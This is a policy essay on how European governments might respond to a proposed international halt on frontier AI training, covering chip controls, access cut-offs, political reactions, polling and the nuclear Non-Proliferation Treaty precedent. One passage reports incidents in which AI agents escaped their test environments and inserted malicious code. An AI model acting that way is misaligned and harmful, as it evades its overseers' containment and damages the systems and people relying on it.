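After two years, 60 percent of the chips would still be running. Mistral needs more chips each year to keep up, so it would suffer sooner than a company that only runs existing models.

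A halt that tracked chips could make sales to Europe easier. The United States restricts chips mainly because it fears that China will obtain them or rent time on them, and inspectors could check for both. If the leading companies also stopped training larger models, they would want fewer new chips, though growing demand for running models might use up the chips this freed.

The danger to Europe comes from the remote shutdown that MIRI's draft agreement allows for. The agreement's US–Chinese council could use it to disable European data centres in a day, while a sales ban would take years to have the same effect. A register that only records where chips are and what they are doing carries much less risk.

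Europe supplies one part of this chain, ASML's chipmaking machines, and the Dutch government already limits their export as part of the American-led controls on China. The machines give Europe some bargaining power but not independence, because the light sources for the most advanced ones come from ASML's plant in California. If a halt also restricted chipmaking, the Dutch government would probably have to share decisions about where new machines go.

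### Staying inside Western controls

Barczentewicz argues that Europe should stay aligned with the United States in a paper for the International Center for Law and Economics, an American research centre with corporate donors on both sides of the issue. The United States and its partners already decide who gets advanced chips based on how much they trust each country. The EU is near the centre of this arrangement but not at it. The original AI Diffusion Rule capped several member states' access, and European governments had to lobby to get the caps lifted.

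Barczentewicz concludes that if the EU positioned itself as a third pole between Washington and Beijing, it would end up "downstream of both", losing American trust without gaining a usable Chinese alternative. Rules that excluded American providers would also hurt European users more than the providers. For example, training a large model on a cluster ranked one tier lower costs about 15 percent more, even at the same hourly price, because breakdowns and delays waste computing time. The better course is to build European capacity through faster permits, more electricity and deeper capital markets, while continuing to buy from American providers.

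The paper came out on 18 May, less than four weeks before the order to Anthropic. That order treated EU citizens exactly like Chinese citizens, even though the EU had not left the Western system. The November chip rule supports Barczentewicz better, because it spared every EU member while adding licence requirements for five other countries. But the stated reason was smuggling risk, so EU members may have been spared for their clean customs records rather than their political loyalty. Trusted status seems to help with access to chips, whose exports officials have spent years sorting by country, but it did not help with access to models in June.

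The argument also understates what Europe could get from China. Barczentewicz says that Chinese technology is not legally available to Europeans, but also that European clouds can run Chinese open-weight models well enough for many uses. Mistral has announced that it will host one of these models.

Advocates of independence argue from the risk that Europe could suddenly lose access. Sevenard and Cook (2026), in *Mythos and the Coming End of European Digital Sovereignty*, see the June order as a sign that access to AI will depend on nationality. They quote the Commission's warning, in an action plan of 7 July, that Europe could remain a "vulnerable user" of systems that others "can suddenly switch off". The plan calls for emergency measures in case a company or a foreign government withdraws a model. Sevenard and Cook want Europe to go further and build models that no outsider can switch off,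 though they doubt that it will provide the cheap electricity, grid connections and money in time. The Commission estimates the investment needed at hundreds of billions of euros.

Some European cloud companies want restrictions as well. In March, 25 of their chief executives asked the Commission to reserve part of public purchasing for European providers and to exclude any provider that foreign law can reach. Barczentewicz replies that even a European company cannot promise immunity from foreign law, because in 2024 a Canadian court ordered France's OVHcloud to hand over data stored in France, Britain and Australia. OVHcloud has appealed. The case is better evidence of a privacy risk than of a cut-off risk, since a Canadian judge could demand data from OVHcloud much more easily than shut down its servers in France.

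Both camps want Europe to build more, but they disagree about how much convenience to give up in the meantime. The answer would depend on the terms of a halt. If it stopped frontier development but let others catch up, European developers would have a fixed target, and independence would require less sacrifice. If it set a low compute cap, Europe could not lawfully build a model equal to the existing American ones, so good relations with Washington would matter more.

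### Guaranteed access or permission case by case

Two versions of a halt could set the same limit on new models but different terms for foreign access. Under one, the agreement would entitle customers in every participating country to use permitted models on the same terms as Americans. Under the other, Washington would approve foreign access one model or one customer at a time, as it did for American organisations when it released Mythos 5 on 26 June.

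With guaranteed access, a French hospital could build its software around an American model and expect to use it for years. The United States could still break its promise, but doing so would endanger an agreement it needed Europeans to enforce. The guarantee would have to bind companies as well as governments, because Anthropic kept Mythos from Europeans in April without an official order. It would also need an exception for dangerous tools, such as a model that can hack into banks. Such a model should not be on general sale anywhere, and Europeans could accept that restriction if the same test applied to Americans.

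Case-by-case permission would be a greater threat during a halt than it is now. Today, a company that loses access to one model can expect a competitor to release something as good within months. During a halt it might wait indefinitely. Washington already treats European technology rules as a trade issue, so it could plausibly link approvals to a trade dispute. But officials can react faster when they do not need other countries' consent, and European governments might welcome that if a permitted model turned out to have a serious flaw. Anthropic accepts that a government should be able to block unsafe models, but it objected that the June order gave no details of the security concern.

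### How open-weight models change the comparison

The damage from a cut-off depends on the next best model available:

loss = days without access × (daily value of the American model − daily value of the substitute) + cost of switching

Suppose an American model is worth €50,000 a day to a bank, and the bank loses access to it for 19 days, as Fable 5's users did. With no substitute, the bank loses €950,000. If it can spend €100,000 to switch to an open-weight model worth €40,000 a day, it loses €290,000, including the switching cost.

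If a halt capped models at today's frontier, losing access to American models would matter less to Europe as open-weight models caught up, and case-by-case permission would give Washington little power over most European customers. If the halt set a low compute cap, permission would remain valuable, especially if the terms also banned new open-weight models and left Europeans relying on ageing ones.

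Downloading a model also makes its users dependent on chips instead of on the model's owner. Models as large as Kimi K3 or Mistral Large 4 need powerful clusters, which under MIRI's draft would mostly be in monitored sites. Anyone able to disable the chips at those sites could stop a European model as easily as an American one.

Organisations that use small models would avoid most of this problem. A clinic that summarises patients' letters with an 8-billion-parameter model needs only one or two chips, well below the draft's threshold for monitoring, and could continue without permission. A bank that relies on the best coding agents doesn't have that option, so it has much more reason to care which kind of halt its government signs.

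## How European governments and publics have responded to calls for a slowdown

No European government has been asked to sign a halt. Since September 2026, they have responded in different ways to weaker proposals, mainly Amodei's call for pacing. Many want stricter testing of frontier models, but hardly any want developers to stop training them. Several are also putting more money into European AI.

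### Von der Leyen's case for pacing

On 16 September, four days after Amodei's essay, European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen endorsed pacing frontier AI in her annual State of the Union address to the European Parliament. She promised to invite the main frontier labs to discuss how the EU could support the industry's efforts, according to The News International's *EU steps up AI safety push with frontier labs talks* (2026). Euronews' *EU's von der Leyen calls for pacing frontier AI models* (2026) reports that she also promised closer cooperation on safety with Canada and Britain.

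Von der Leyen's main argument was that the chief executives of the most advanced companies were saying it was time to slow down on "self-recursive models", and "if the people developing the technology are clear, then we should be too" (Soares and Jahangir, 2026, *What Von der Leyen's State of the Union Means*). A limit on recursive self-improvement would affect Anthropic and OpenAI long before it affected Mistral, so her endorsement required little of European developers.

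The people developing the technology disagreed about slowing down. Stanciuc (2026) notes in *Ursula Von der Leyen backs AI slowdown* that Sam Altman and Elon Musk backed Amodei on the day his essay appeared. But Mark Zuckerberg of Meta argued the day before the speech that competition already gives labs a reason to build safely, and Mensch had also refused to slow down. Von der Leyen had better evidence in the incidents she mentioned, in which AI agents had escaped their test environments and inserted malicious code, because these are worrying regardless of the chief executives' motives.

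Soares and Jahangir collected reactions from critics with different complaints. Cori Crider of the Future of Tech Institute disliked hearing Amodei's rhetoric "copied almost wholesale". Bram Vranken of Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, found it ironic that von der Leyen praised guardrails while her Commission was loosening digital rules with the industry's help. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against uncontrolled AI development, welcomed her directness about the risks but found no clear red lines and no answer to what Europe would do about a system that nobody could show to be under human control.

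Von der Leyen gave no date for the meeting with the labs and did not say which companies she would invite. The European Commission's *State of the Union 2026* (2026), a list of quotes and pledges from the speech, repeats the plan without adding to it. Because the Commission enforces EU competition law, it could offer to tell the companies which agreements on the pace of development it would tolerate. It could ask for something in return, such as access for European evaluators.

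In her *State of the Union 2026 Address* (2026), von der Leyen told Parliament that the fate of Europe "must remain in the hands of Europeans". Yet she also argued that Europe could profit from frontier AI without developing it, a year after describing European AI as essential to the continent's future independence. Nicole Lemke, a researcher at the think tank interface, saw a difficulty with this approach, because expertise at the frontier builds on itself and includes the ability to evaluate other people's models. A Europe that left the training of large models to others could find it harder to check whether they were slowing down.

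Members of the European Parliament gave the speech a mixed response, according to Euronews' *Is curtailing AI an illusion for the EU* (2026). Sceptics among them noted that most of the leading developers are outside Europe. The AI Act gives the EU real power over models sold there, but the sceptics' objection does apply to the part of pacing that worries Amodei most, the use of unreleased models for research inside American companies. Even if Europe refused to buy a model, its developer could still use it in California.

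### Objections from Paris and Berlin

France and Germany were less receptive to a slowdown than von der Leyen. Roland Lescure, the French finance minister, saw self-interest in the leading companies' calls for one. Germany's digital ministry called stopping AI development unrealistic, given Europe's need for digital sovereignty, as Loeve and colleagues reported two days after the speech.

The ministry's answer combines a prediction about whether a halt is achievable with a preference against one. Europe's wish for its own AI is a reason for Germany to oppose a halt, but it is little evidence of whether the United States and China could agree to one. The prediction is more convincing if the ministry meant that European governments would refuse to take part. Digital sovereignty would then be one of the obstacles to a halt, and the two aims would conflict more directly than in anything von der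 Leyen described.

Neither Lescure nor the German ministry was arguing against safety rules in general. Within days, Chancellor Friedrich Merz signed an international appeal for tighter control of frontier models, and President Emmanuel Macron wrote his own appeal within two months.

### What governments have put their names to

Norway and Finland led the first appeal, published on 21 September during the opening week of the UN General Assembly. *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) lists 22 leaders and ministers from 20 countries and the European Commission. Eight of the countries belong to the EU: Denmark, Estonia, Finland, Germany, Ireland, Latvia, the Netherlands and Spain.

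The signatories called for mandatory testing before companies deploy a model, and for independent evaluators with enough access to judge the risks. They also wanted UN members to explore a new institution that could set standards, enable verification and "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed". Convening states would not in itself stop a training run. Governments might eventually use the institution to negotiate a halt, but the signatories did not commit to supporting one. They committed to strengthening oversight without widening the gap between countries in access to AI's benefits, which is the concern of countries that buy most of their AI from elsewhere.

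*Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that France, Britain, the United States and China were not among the first signatories. Britain was planning its own agreement. The absence of the United States and China matters most because they have the leading developers. The next day, Trump rejected any international scheme to govern AI, while Macron and Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, pressed for stronger controls, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Statement* (Aguirre, 2026).

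Anthony Aguirre, who runs the institute, welcomed the leaders' calls but wanted much more. He asked every country to license AI systems before development as well as before release, to halt the most dangerous capabilities (especially recursive self-improvement), and to bar from its market any company that fails basic safety requirements. The governments' appeal included only a weaker form of the first demand, testing before deployment.

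On 9 November, about 50 people, including heads of government and leaders of the major labs, joined Macron for talks in Paris and online, according to Open Magazine's *Macron Sets Out Three AI Safety Priorities* (2026). Macron said afterwards that the participants supported independent public assessments of advanced models, faster alerts about serious incidents and accountability for developers.

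Fewer governments backed the resulting Paris Call than the September appeal, but ten companies also signed it. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) names six countries, of which France, Finland and the Netherlands are in the EU. The companies include Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft. They also include Mistral, Black Forest Labs and Hugging Face, whose leaders or lobbyists had spent September criticising American calls for a slowdown. They could all sign because the text is about how to test and manage frontier models. It supports common technical standards, a shared public collection of evaluation tools and results, and attention to risks such as loss of control.

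*AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the companies also promised shutdown mechanisms, but that CeSIA, a French AI safety group, complained that the call lacks effective enforcement. The wording supports this complaint, since the signatories promise strict compliance with safety standards that "competent national authorities" establish or recognise. That promise refers to actual law in the EU, where the AI Act applies, but an American company can keep it without doing much in the United States, where the administration relies on self-regulation.

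The official versions of the *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) differ on verification. The copy from the Élysée, the French presidency, lists verification among the areas where participants agreed that results were urgent. The same sentence in the Canadian copy mentions transparency, incident reporting and risk management, but not verification. The signatories may have edited the text during the day. This small difference would matter a great deal in a halt, because no government can trust a limit on training unless it can verify that others are observing it.

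### From the Dublin summit to December's investment drive

Four days after the Paris talks, European leaders met in Dublin to discuss AI. Their guests included Mensch and Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks who has warned for years that AI could escape human control. Euronews' *EU leaders discuss how to boost Europe's AI industry* (2026) reports that they discussed how Europe could build an AI industry while developing the technology responsibly. The choice of guests put both aims on the agenda but let the leaders avoid choosing between them, because they could agree that Mistral should be responsible without deciding whether it should stop.

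The emphasis then moved towards catching up. On 30 November an EU envoy warned that Europe had 12 to 18 months left in which to do it. That deadline falls between the end of November 2027 and the end of May 2028, so the gigafactories would miss it even if they opened on schedule in mid-2028. Mistral would have to rely on its own expansion. If it is now 17 to 22 points behind the American leaders, and they keep to the frontier's usual pace of 14 points a year, the required pace is:

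- in 18 months, from 17 points behind: 14 + 17 ÷ 1.5 = about 25 points a year
- in 12 months, from 22 points behind: 14 + 22 ÷ 1 = 36 points a year

Mistral probably improved by 20 to 35 points a year with the jump to Large 4, so it could only just meet the envoy's deadline if the frontier does not speed up. If the frontier has already sped up to about 26 points a year, Mistral would need to gain 37 to 48 points a year. A slowdown by the American companies would therefore make the deadline much easier to meet, but people who issue such warnings tend to ask for money instead.

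In little more than three weeks, France went from hosting safety talks to promoting investment. On 2 December, at a summit for technology founders, Macron's office published another Paris call, this time for European technological and industrial leadership (Élysée, *Paris call for European technological and industrial leaders*, 2026). It appeared alongside the launch of EFAI, a public-private initiative for European research in sovereign AI. Eight European groups also agreed in Paris to work together to "win the AI race", according to Euronews' *Eight European groups agree in Paris to collaborate* (2026). On 3 December, Macron called for faster investment.

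The Dutch government has been more explicit about wanting both. Its national AI strategy, as summarised by NL Digital Government, has three objectives: competitiveness, AI sovereignty, and safe and responsible use. The strategy aims to reduce dependence on other countries while seeking international agreements on the risks of advanced models. In June, four days after Washington cut off foreign access to Anthropic's newest models, Dutch members of parliament Klos and Dassen proposed a motion, *Motie van dem leden Klos en Dassen* (2026). They argued that access to a strategic technology must not depend on unilateral decisions by third countries, and asked the government to take the lead, with European partners, in improving the conditions for building frontier models. The Dutch prime minister signed the September appeal, and the foreign ministry published the *Paris Declaration on AI safety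 and security* (Government.nl, 2026) as its own diplomatic statement.

| | On slowing or controlling frontier AI | On European AI |
|---|---|---|
| European Commission | Backs pacing, mainly of self-improving models, and mandatory testing | Supports gigafactories and frontier projects, though its president puts use first |
| France | Finance minister suspects the leaders' motives; president wants evaluation and accountability | Wants faster investment and research in sovereign AI |
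| Germany | Digital ministry calls a stop unrealistic; chancellor backs mandatory testing | Treats digital sovereignty as a reason not to stop |
| Netherlands | Backs mandatory testing and international agreements | Wants less dependence on other countries |

### What surveys can tell governments

Surveys suggest that many Europeans would accept strict limits on AI, though the most useful polling comes from Britain, outside the EU. In January 2025, YouGov polled 2,344 British adults for ControlAI, a group that campaigns for a ban on superintelligence. Sixty percent supported outlawing the development of "smarter-than-human" AI, and 63 percent supported prohibiting systems that can make themselves smarter or more powerful. Eighty-seven percent wanted a law requiring developers to prove their systems are safe before release.

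Chance alone could explain only a small error in a sample of that size:

margin of error = 1.96 × √(0.6 × 0.4 ÷ 2,344) = about 2 percentage points

The wording leaves much more room for doubt. Respondents might take "smarter than human" to mean a calculator, today's chatbots or a machine that could run a country. People also tend to agree with a safety measure when the question doesn't mention any drawbacks. A campaign group chose the topics, which doesn't make the results wrong but made it unlikely that anyone would ask about the benefits people would give up.

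Other surveys have covered more of the EU with milder questions. The European Commission's Special Eurobarometer 554 interviewed more than 26,000 people in all member states in spring 2024. Just over 60 percent viewed robots and AI at work positively, while 84 percent thought AI in the workplace needed careful management to protect privacy and ensure transparency. These questions were about AI at work, so the answers don't show whether respondents would support a slowdown in training frontier models.

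In the first half of 2025, Pew Research Center asked adults in 25 countries whether the growing use of AI in daily life made them more concerned or more excited (*How People Around the World View AI*, 2025). Ten of the countries were European, including France, Germany, Italy and Poland. About half of Italians were more concerned than excited, the same share as in the United States. In the median country, 53 percent trusted the EU to regulate AI effectively, compared with 37 percent for the United States and 27 percent for China.

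The question about trust comes closest to addressing digital sovereignty, but it covers only one meaning of the term, having a say over the rules. Someone can trust the EU to regulate AI and still be happy to use ChatGPT. Respondents also answered before AI agents broke into real systems, which might have increased support for a slowdown, and before the US government switched off a model that Europeans were using, which might have increased support for European alternatives.

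None of the three surveys asked people to choose between slowing AI down and depending less on American technology. Separate questions cannot answer that. Suppose 60 percent of Germans supported a ban on more powerful AI and 80 percent wanted less dependence on American companies. At least 40 percent would have to hold both views, since:

smallest possible overlap = 60 + 80 − 100 = 40 percent

But the figures would not show which aim those people would give up if they had to. A pollster could ask whether they would still support a ban if it meant, as a low compute cap would, that no European company could build a model as good as the American ones already on sale. For a ceiling at today's frontier, a fair question would be whether they would support a ban that let European companies catch up but stopped anyone from going further. Support might well differ a good deal between the two, so a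 minister should be wary of anyone who claims a public mandate for "a pause".

### A hedge or a contradiction

Europe can look hypocritical when it asks others to slow down while trying to catch up, but doing both can be prudent because no European government controls whether a slowdown happens. Investment in European data centres and engineers will be useful if the United States refuses to slow down, and will bring Europe closer to the leaders if they do. That investment loses most of its value only under a limit low enough to stop Mistral as well.

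A rough calculation shows how likely such a limit would have to be before Europe should hold back. Suppose that €1 billion of computing capacity is worth €1.6 billion to Europe if Mistral can keep training larger models, but only €0.4 billion under a low compute cap. If q is the probability of the cap:

expected value = 1.6 × (1 − q) + 0.4 × q = 1.6 − 1.2q

The investment is worth making if q is below 50 percent. Designing the site to run existing models well too might raise its value under the cap to €0.8 billion, which would raise that threshold to 75 percent. These amounts are invented, but the real probability of a cap over the next few years is surely well below either threshold, because Trump has rejected international controls and neither the September appeal nor the Paris Call mentions a compute cap.

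The hedge somewhat weakens Europe's credibility. If Europe asks Californian developers to wait while France tries to win the race, an American official can reasonably suspect the same self-interest that Lescure sees in the Americans. American opponents of a slowdown already warn that it would help China, and Europe's ambitions let them make a similar but weaker argument about Europe. Von der Leyen could answer it by stating that any limit would also bind European developers when they reached it, but her speech and the two appeals left that open.

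Investment can also change what governments want. Once companies and states have spent tens of billions of euros on gigafactories, the owners, their lenders and the regions that host them will have a reason to oppose a low limit on training. The German ministry was already using digital sovereignty as an argument against a halt before anyone had built a gigafactory. A government that wants to keep both options could write into its contracts what happens if a halt takes effect, for example by agreeing to buy computing time for running models instead of training them.

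The Dutch position comes closest to a deliberate hedge among the European ones, because a single strategy contains both aims. The French position is consistent so long as control means testing and accountability, since Macron can ask for these without asking Mistral to slow down. It would be harder to maintain if testing showed that a new French model was too dangerous to continue training. The Commission already has a harder problem, because its president supports pacing frontier AI development and doubts that Europe needs to develop frontier AI itself, while its proposed Cloud and AI Development Act would fund attempts to reach or exceed the frontier.

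## What Europe could ask for, and what it could do without Washington

Under MIRI's draft agreement, the United States and China could change the halt's limits after a European government had signed. They would initially hold the only two seats on the agreement's Executive Council, and MIRI expects other countries to follow them.

### A council of two

The Executive Council would set policy, appoint the head of the technical body that runs the agreement, and approve challenge inspections. Its two members, Washington and Beijing, would both have to agree to any new measure, and either could veto a decision of the technical body. In an emergency, the head of that body could immediately lower the compute limits or widen the ban on research, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the Council approved it. Washington and Beijing could therefore reduce the size of the largest model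 Mistral may train without any European government having a vote.

Other countries could join the Council's debates and see sensitive information only if the Council chose them. Only Council members would pay for the regular budget.

Scher and colleagues hope to attract members by offering security and access to AI infrastructure, and they allow sanctions against countries that stay out. Members would normally refuse to sell AI chips or chipmaking machines to non-members, and could go further to disrupt a dangerous project. Europe depends on American chips, so it would have little real choice about joining. As a member, it would have to obey limits that two other powers could rewrite, which is hard to reconcile with having a say over the rules.

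The draft keeps the Council small so that fewer governments have to consent and the rules can change faster. They may need to change often if better methods keep cutting the computation a model needs. The draft also treats the United States and China as the two countries without which no agreement would work. But the Council could admit countries with "specific leverage over AI development", and the draft accepts that large economies and the permanent members of the UN Security Council, which include France and Britain, will join only if it suits them. European governments could therefore treat the two-seat Council as a starting point for negotiation.

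### The nuclear precedent

Western Europe has faced a similar choice before. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, drafted mostly by the United States and the Soviet Union, lets five states keep nuclear weapons and forbids its other members to acquire them. West Germany had renounced making nuclear weapons in 1954, but it still worried the superpowers more than any other country did. President Kennedy told the Soviet foreign minister that Germany was America's "particular concern", according to the Wilson Center's *The Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty and the German Nuclear Question*.

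*The Non-Proliferation Treaty and Germany* (Malin, 1967), an American briefing paper, describes German resentment that Washington had sought Moscow's agreement to a treaty text before consulting its allies. Chancellor Kurt Georg Kiesinger reportedly wanted the treaty limited to perhaps 15 years to make it acceptable to his party. Europeans would have the same grievance if the United States and China settled a halt between themselves and then invited others to sign.

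Inspections also caused trouble. Euratom, the European Atomic Energy Community, already inspected civil nuclear plants in its member states. The Wilson Center, an American research institute that publishes declassified documents, says officials in six European capitals feared that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) would take over Euratom's work. Europeans also worried that inspectors from nuclear-armed states would steal commercial secrets. The inspection rules obliged only countries without nuclear weapons to accept inspectors. West Germany and Italy called a Soviet version of the rules discriminatory, according to an official history of the talks that the State Department (2018) released.

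Italy objected to a permanent treaty as well. Its delegate told the Eighteen Nation Committee on Disarmament in Geneva that it is "not the lot of man to pledge eternity".

The countries without nuclear weapons obtained four main concessions:

- Civilian technology: the right to use nuclear energy for peaceful purposes moved from the preamble into the treaty itself. Italy also wanted a guaranteed supply of nuclear material and equipment, but the final text promises only to facilitate exchange.
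- Disarmament: all parties, including the nuclear-armed ones, promised to negotiate in good faith towards ending the arms race. West Germany had asked for something more concrete, but neither superpower would list specific measures. All five states still have nuclear weapons.
- Duration: the treaty would run for 25 years at first, with a review after five years and more if a majority asked for them. In 1995 the members made it permanent.
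- Euratom: its members could negotiate with the IAEA together. Euratom went on inspecting, and the IAEA checked its work.

They got the last of these partly by waiting. In July 1968 NZPA-Reuter's *More Will Sign Soon* reported that Italy, Belgium, Luxembourg and the Netherlands would sign once Euratom cleared them to. Euratom and the IAEA reached their agreement in 1973, and the Euratom countries without nuclear weapons did not ratify the treaty until 1975. According to the State Department history, the chief American negotiator, William Foster, had foreseen that they could withhold ratification "if negotiations became sticky".

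The comparison between nuclear weapons and AI fails partly because AI, unlike nuclear weapons, is sold to the public. OpenAI and Anthropic sell access to their models across Europe, so a halt that froze the American lead would bring in revenue as well as power. That strengthens Europe's grievance, but it also makes a bargain easier, because the leading companies want European customers.

West Germany had never built the nuclear weapons it gave up under the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Mistral, however, already trains models larger than MIRI's low compute cap would allow, so Europe would have to stop something it is doing now. But the treaty let the five nuclear-armed states keep building weapons, while MIRI's draft would also stop American and Chinese companies from training models above the cap. Europeans could fairly call the Council seats discriminatory, and perhaps the exemption for existing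 models, but not the limit on new training.

### Terms Europe could ask for

Some terms that would suit Europe would make it harder to keep every developer below the agreed level, while others would help.

| Term | What Europe would gain | Effect on the halt |
|---|---|---|
| Room to train up to the ceiling | Mistral could match the best permitted models | Slightly weaker under a ceiling at today's frontier, much weaker under a low compute cap |
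| Guaranteed access to permitted models | Protection against a sudden cut-off | Little, if dangerous models are an exception for everyone |
| A Council seat with a veto | A say over changes | Slower to tighten, harder to lift too soon |
| European inspectors | Protection for trade secrets, and independent information | Stronger, if they also visit American and Chinese sites |
| Limits on leaders' unreleased models | A smaller hidden lead | Stronger |
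| A fixed expiry date | No permanent freeze | Weaker |

Room to train has a cost even if the ceiling applies equally to everyone, because each developer that reaches the ceiling is another one that might cross it. If each has a probability p of doing so in a given year before inspectors notice, then for n developers over t years:

chance of at least one breach = 1 − (1 − p)^(n × t)

If each developer had an independent 1 percent chance of a breach each year, the chance of at least one breach in ten years would be 26 percent with three developers and 33 percent with four. The 1 percent figure is invented, and good inspections could make the real chance much smaller. A European government could therefore offer unusually open inspections in return for Mistral being allowed to catch up.

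Giving Europe room to catch up under a low compute cap would mean exempting it from the cap. Japan, South Korea and India could each ask for the same, and the cap would soon apply to hardly anyone. A safer concession would be for an American company to place a copy of a permitted model's weights with a European host. Europe would then have a strong model that nobody could withdraw, without anyone having to train a new one. The copy would need very good protection against theft, and it would do little to help Europe build its own models.

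Guaranteed access is the easiest term to reconcile with a halt. Forethought, a research group, argues in *How can the middle powers avoid getting trounced* that middle powers should insist on the same commercial terms as American companies, and on comparable access for their armed forces. It adds that AI companies would benefit too, because a bigger market means more customers and higher prices. Italy's failure to secure a guaranteed nuclear supply suggests the wording matters. A promise to "facilitate" access would not have helped anyone in June, when Washington's order took Anthropic's newest models offline. A useful clause would set a minimum notice period, list the grounds for refusal and let an outside body settle disputes.

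Even a good clause can fail, so Europe would need a fallback. Leicht's *Import Imperatives* recommends that middle powers combine their own models below the frontier with supply deals with several foreign providers. A halt would allow both if its limit left room for useful European models.

A Council seat is harder to judge. Each new member with a veto makes agreement less likely. If each member independently supports a proposal with probability s:

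chance of agreement = s^(number of members)

If s, each member's independent chance of agreeing to a change, is 90 percent, two members both agree 81 percent of the time, three all agree 73 percent of the time, and five 59 percent. Adding members would therefore be a serious weakness if the Council had to tighten a limit quickly, but it would also make limits harder to loosen. A European veto would make it harder for Washington and Beijing to end the halt together out of impatience, which would endanger Europe too.

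Europe could accept a narrower veto, perhaps one covering only decisions to raise or lift the limits and decisions about European sites. The other members could then still tighten the rules in an emergency. European governments would also have to decide who held the seat. If the EU held it, its members would have to agree on a position before each vote, which might take longer than the thirty days an emergency change lasts. France could hold it instead, but the other 26 EU members would have to trust France to represent them.

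Euratom is a good model for inspections. EU inspectors could monitor European data centres and report to the agreement's technical body, which would check their work. American and Chinese officials would then have less reason to examine Mistral's code. Europe should also ask to send its own inspectors to American and Chinese sites. In 1967 Canada was prepared to drop its complaint about discriminatory inspections if the United States and Britain publicly accepted inspections of their own peaceful nuclear activities. A third team of inspectors would also be useful because the agreement's two leading members distrust each other.

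Limits on unreleased models would shrink the leading companies' hidden advantage over Mistral. They would also make the halt more effective, because a company could otherwise use a secret model above the ceiling for research that brought it closer to superintelligence. The limits would be politically difficult, because American companies would have to give up tools they already have and let inspectors confirm it. Europe should ask for a date and a test, because a promise to negotiate in good faith about unreleased models might achieve very little, like the disarmament pledge in the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty.

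### Why an expiry date is a poor bargain

A fixed end date for the halt would seem to protect Europe from permanent American dominance. West Germany and Italy both wanted one for the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) in 1967. In May, Baron Guttenberg, a senior official on Chancellor Kiesinger's staff, pressed the US secretary of state to limit the treaty's duration, according to the Wilson Center's *German Views on NPT and NATO* (1967). In July, Italy proposed letting countries leave after the first review conference.

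The U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency's *Italian Proposal for Modification of Withdrawal Provision* (1967) records the American reply. The treaty banned making nuclear weapons but allowed much of the preparation, such as running power reactors and stockpiling plutonium. American officials argued that if countries knew they could leave after five years, some would prepare in advance, and others would follow for fear of being left behind. They called this the "eight months pregnant" argument. Rinaldo Petrignani, the Italian diplomat they were talking to, said he had never quite understood it before but now did.

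The argument applies well to AI. If a company knew when the halt would end, it could legally spend the time before then buying chips for running permitted models, collecting training data and hiring researchers. It could then start the largest training run in history on the first day after the halt. For this reason, the draft would let the Council limit the number of AI chips made each year.

Europe would probably lose such a race, since American companies would restart with far more chips than Mistral.

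Scher and colleagues would end the halt when certain conditions were met, which might include an AI safety field with a record of solving safety problems over several years, expert agreement that its methods work, and strong controls on misuse. They doubt that five years would be enough and think the halt might last for decades. Europe has good reason to worry about who would decide that the conditions had been met. It could ask for regular reviews and for European scientists on the panel judging the evidence, with the halt staying in force unless members agreed to end it.

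Regular reviews helped in 1968. West Germany's negotiator later told Australian diplomats that the new provision for five-year reviews had allayed concern about the treaty's length, according to the *Cablegram from Mission to the United Nations to Department of External Affairs*.

### What Europe could withhold

ASML, the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, is Europe's most obvious source of leverage. If the Dutch government blocked new deliveries, chipmakers could keep using the machines they have, so the effect would build over years. A ban on spare parts and maintenance would disrupt production sooner. Either measure would hit factories in Taiwan and South Korea first, then Nvidia, and then every European data centre waiting for Nvidia's chips.

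The United States could retaliate by holding back the light sources that ASML makes in California. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* adds that American export rules already cover some chipmaking equipment made abroad with American technology. Washington could therefore block ASML sales that the Dutch government wanted. Leicht, in *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong*, accepts that countries in the chip supply chain have real leverage but calls using it "economically suicidal".

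That is right about an embargo, but a government can use ASML's position without one. MIRI's draft would require the Council's consent to every transfer of AI chipmaking equipment, even between members. The agreement could hardly work without Dutch cooperation, since Dutch officials license ASML's exports. The Netherlands could refuse to hand that licensing power to Washington and Beijing unless Europe got a seat. ASML would keep selling machines in the meantime, so the United States would have much less reason to retaliate.

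The single market gives Europe another kind of leverage. The AI Act allows fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover for the developers of general-purpose models, or €1.2 billion for a company with €40 billion in revenue, and the Commission can restrict a model's sale. But an American company will obey only if Europe is worth the trouble:

it stays if profit from Europe > cost of complying

Suppose an American company earns €5 billion a year in profit from Europe. It would accept evaluators at a cost of €50 million. But if Europe demanded that it stop using its best unreleased model for research, and the company valued that research at €20 billion, it would leave the European market. Europeans would lose access to its products, and the research would continue in California. Europe can therefore use access to its market to obtain tests, documents and incident reports, but not to force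 an American company to halt.

Leicht doubts Europe can get even that much. He expects companies to ask the US administration for help whenever a European rule becomes too annoying, and thinks European governments are selective about which disputes they take on because they fear retaliation. He also thinks European attempts to control American developers harden American opposition to AI safety in general. This is a fair warning about rules that seem to target American companies, but it applies less to testing, which Amodei himself wants governments to require. Von der Leyen has promised a meeting with the labs, which would be a good place to ask for more.

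Europe has the most leverage once the United States and China want a halt, and much less power to make Washington want one. The two countries would then need Dutch export licences, access to European data centres and governments willing to enforce the rules, as the superpowers once needed the Euratom countries to ratify the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Europe could use that need to change the halt's terms.

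### A coalition of middle powers

Some campaigners think middle powers could start without the superpowers. In *How middle powers may prevent the development of artificial superintelligence*, Amadori and colleagues propose a binding agreement that would pressure others to accept a verification system like MIRI's. They think most middle powers can otherwise only side with a superpower and hope it respects their sovereignty after it wins, which they call the "Vassal's Wager".

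The pressure would increase in steps:

1. Members restrict exports of AI hardware and software to non-members, and restrict imports of AI services from them.
2. If a country continues dangerous research outside the verification system, members impose stronger export controls and targeted sanctions.
3. Broad embargoes follow, and finally complete economic isolation.
4. In extreme cases, members treat the research as an imminent armed attack and claim a right to self-defence.

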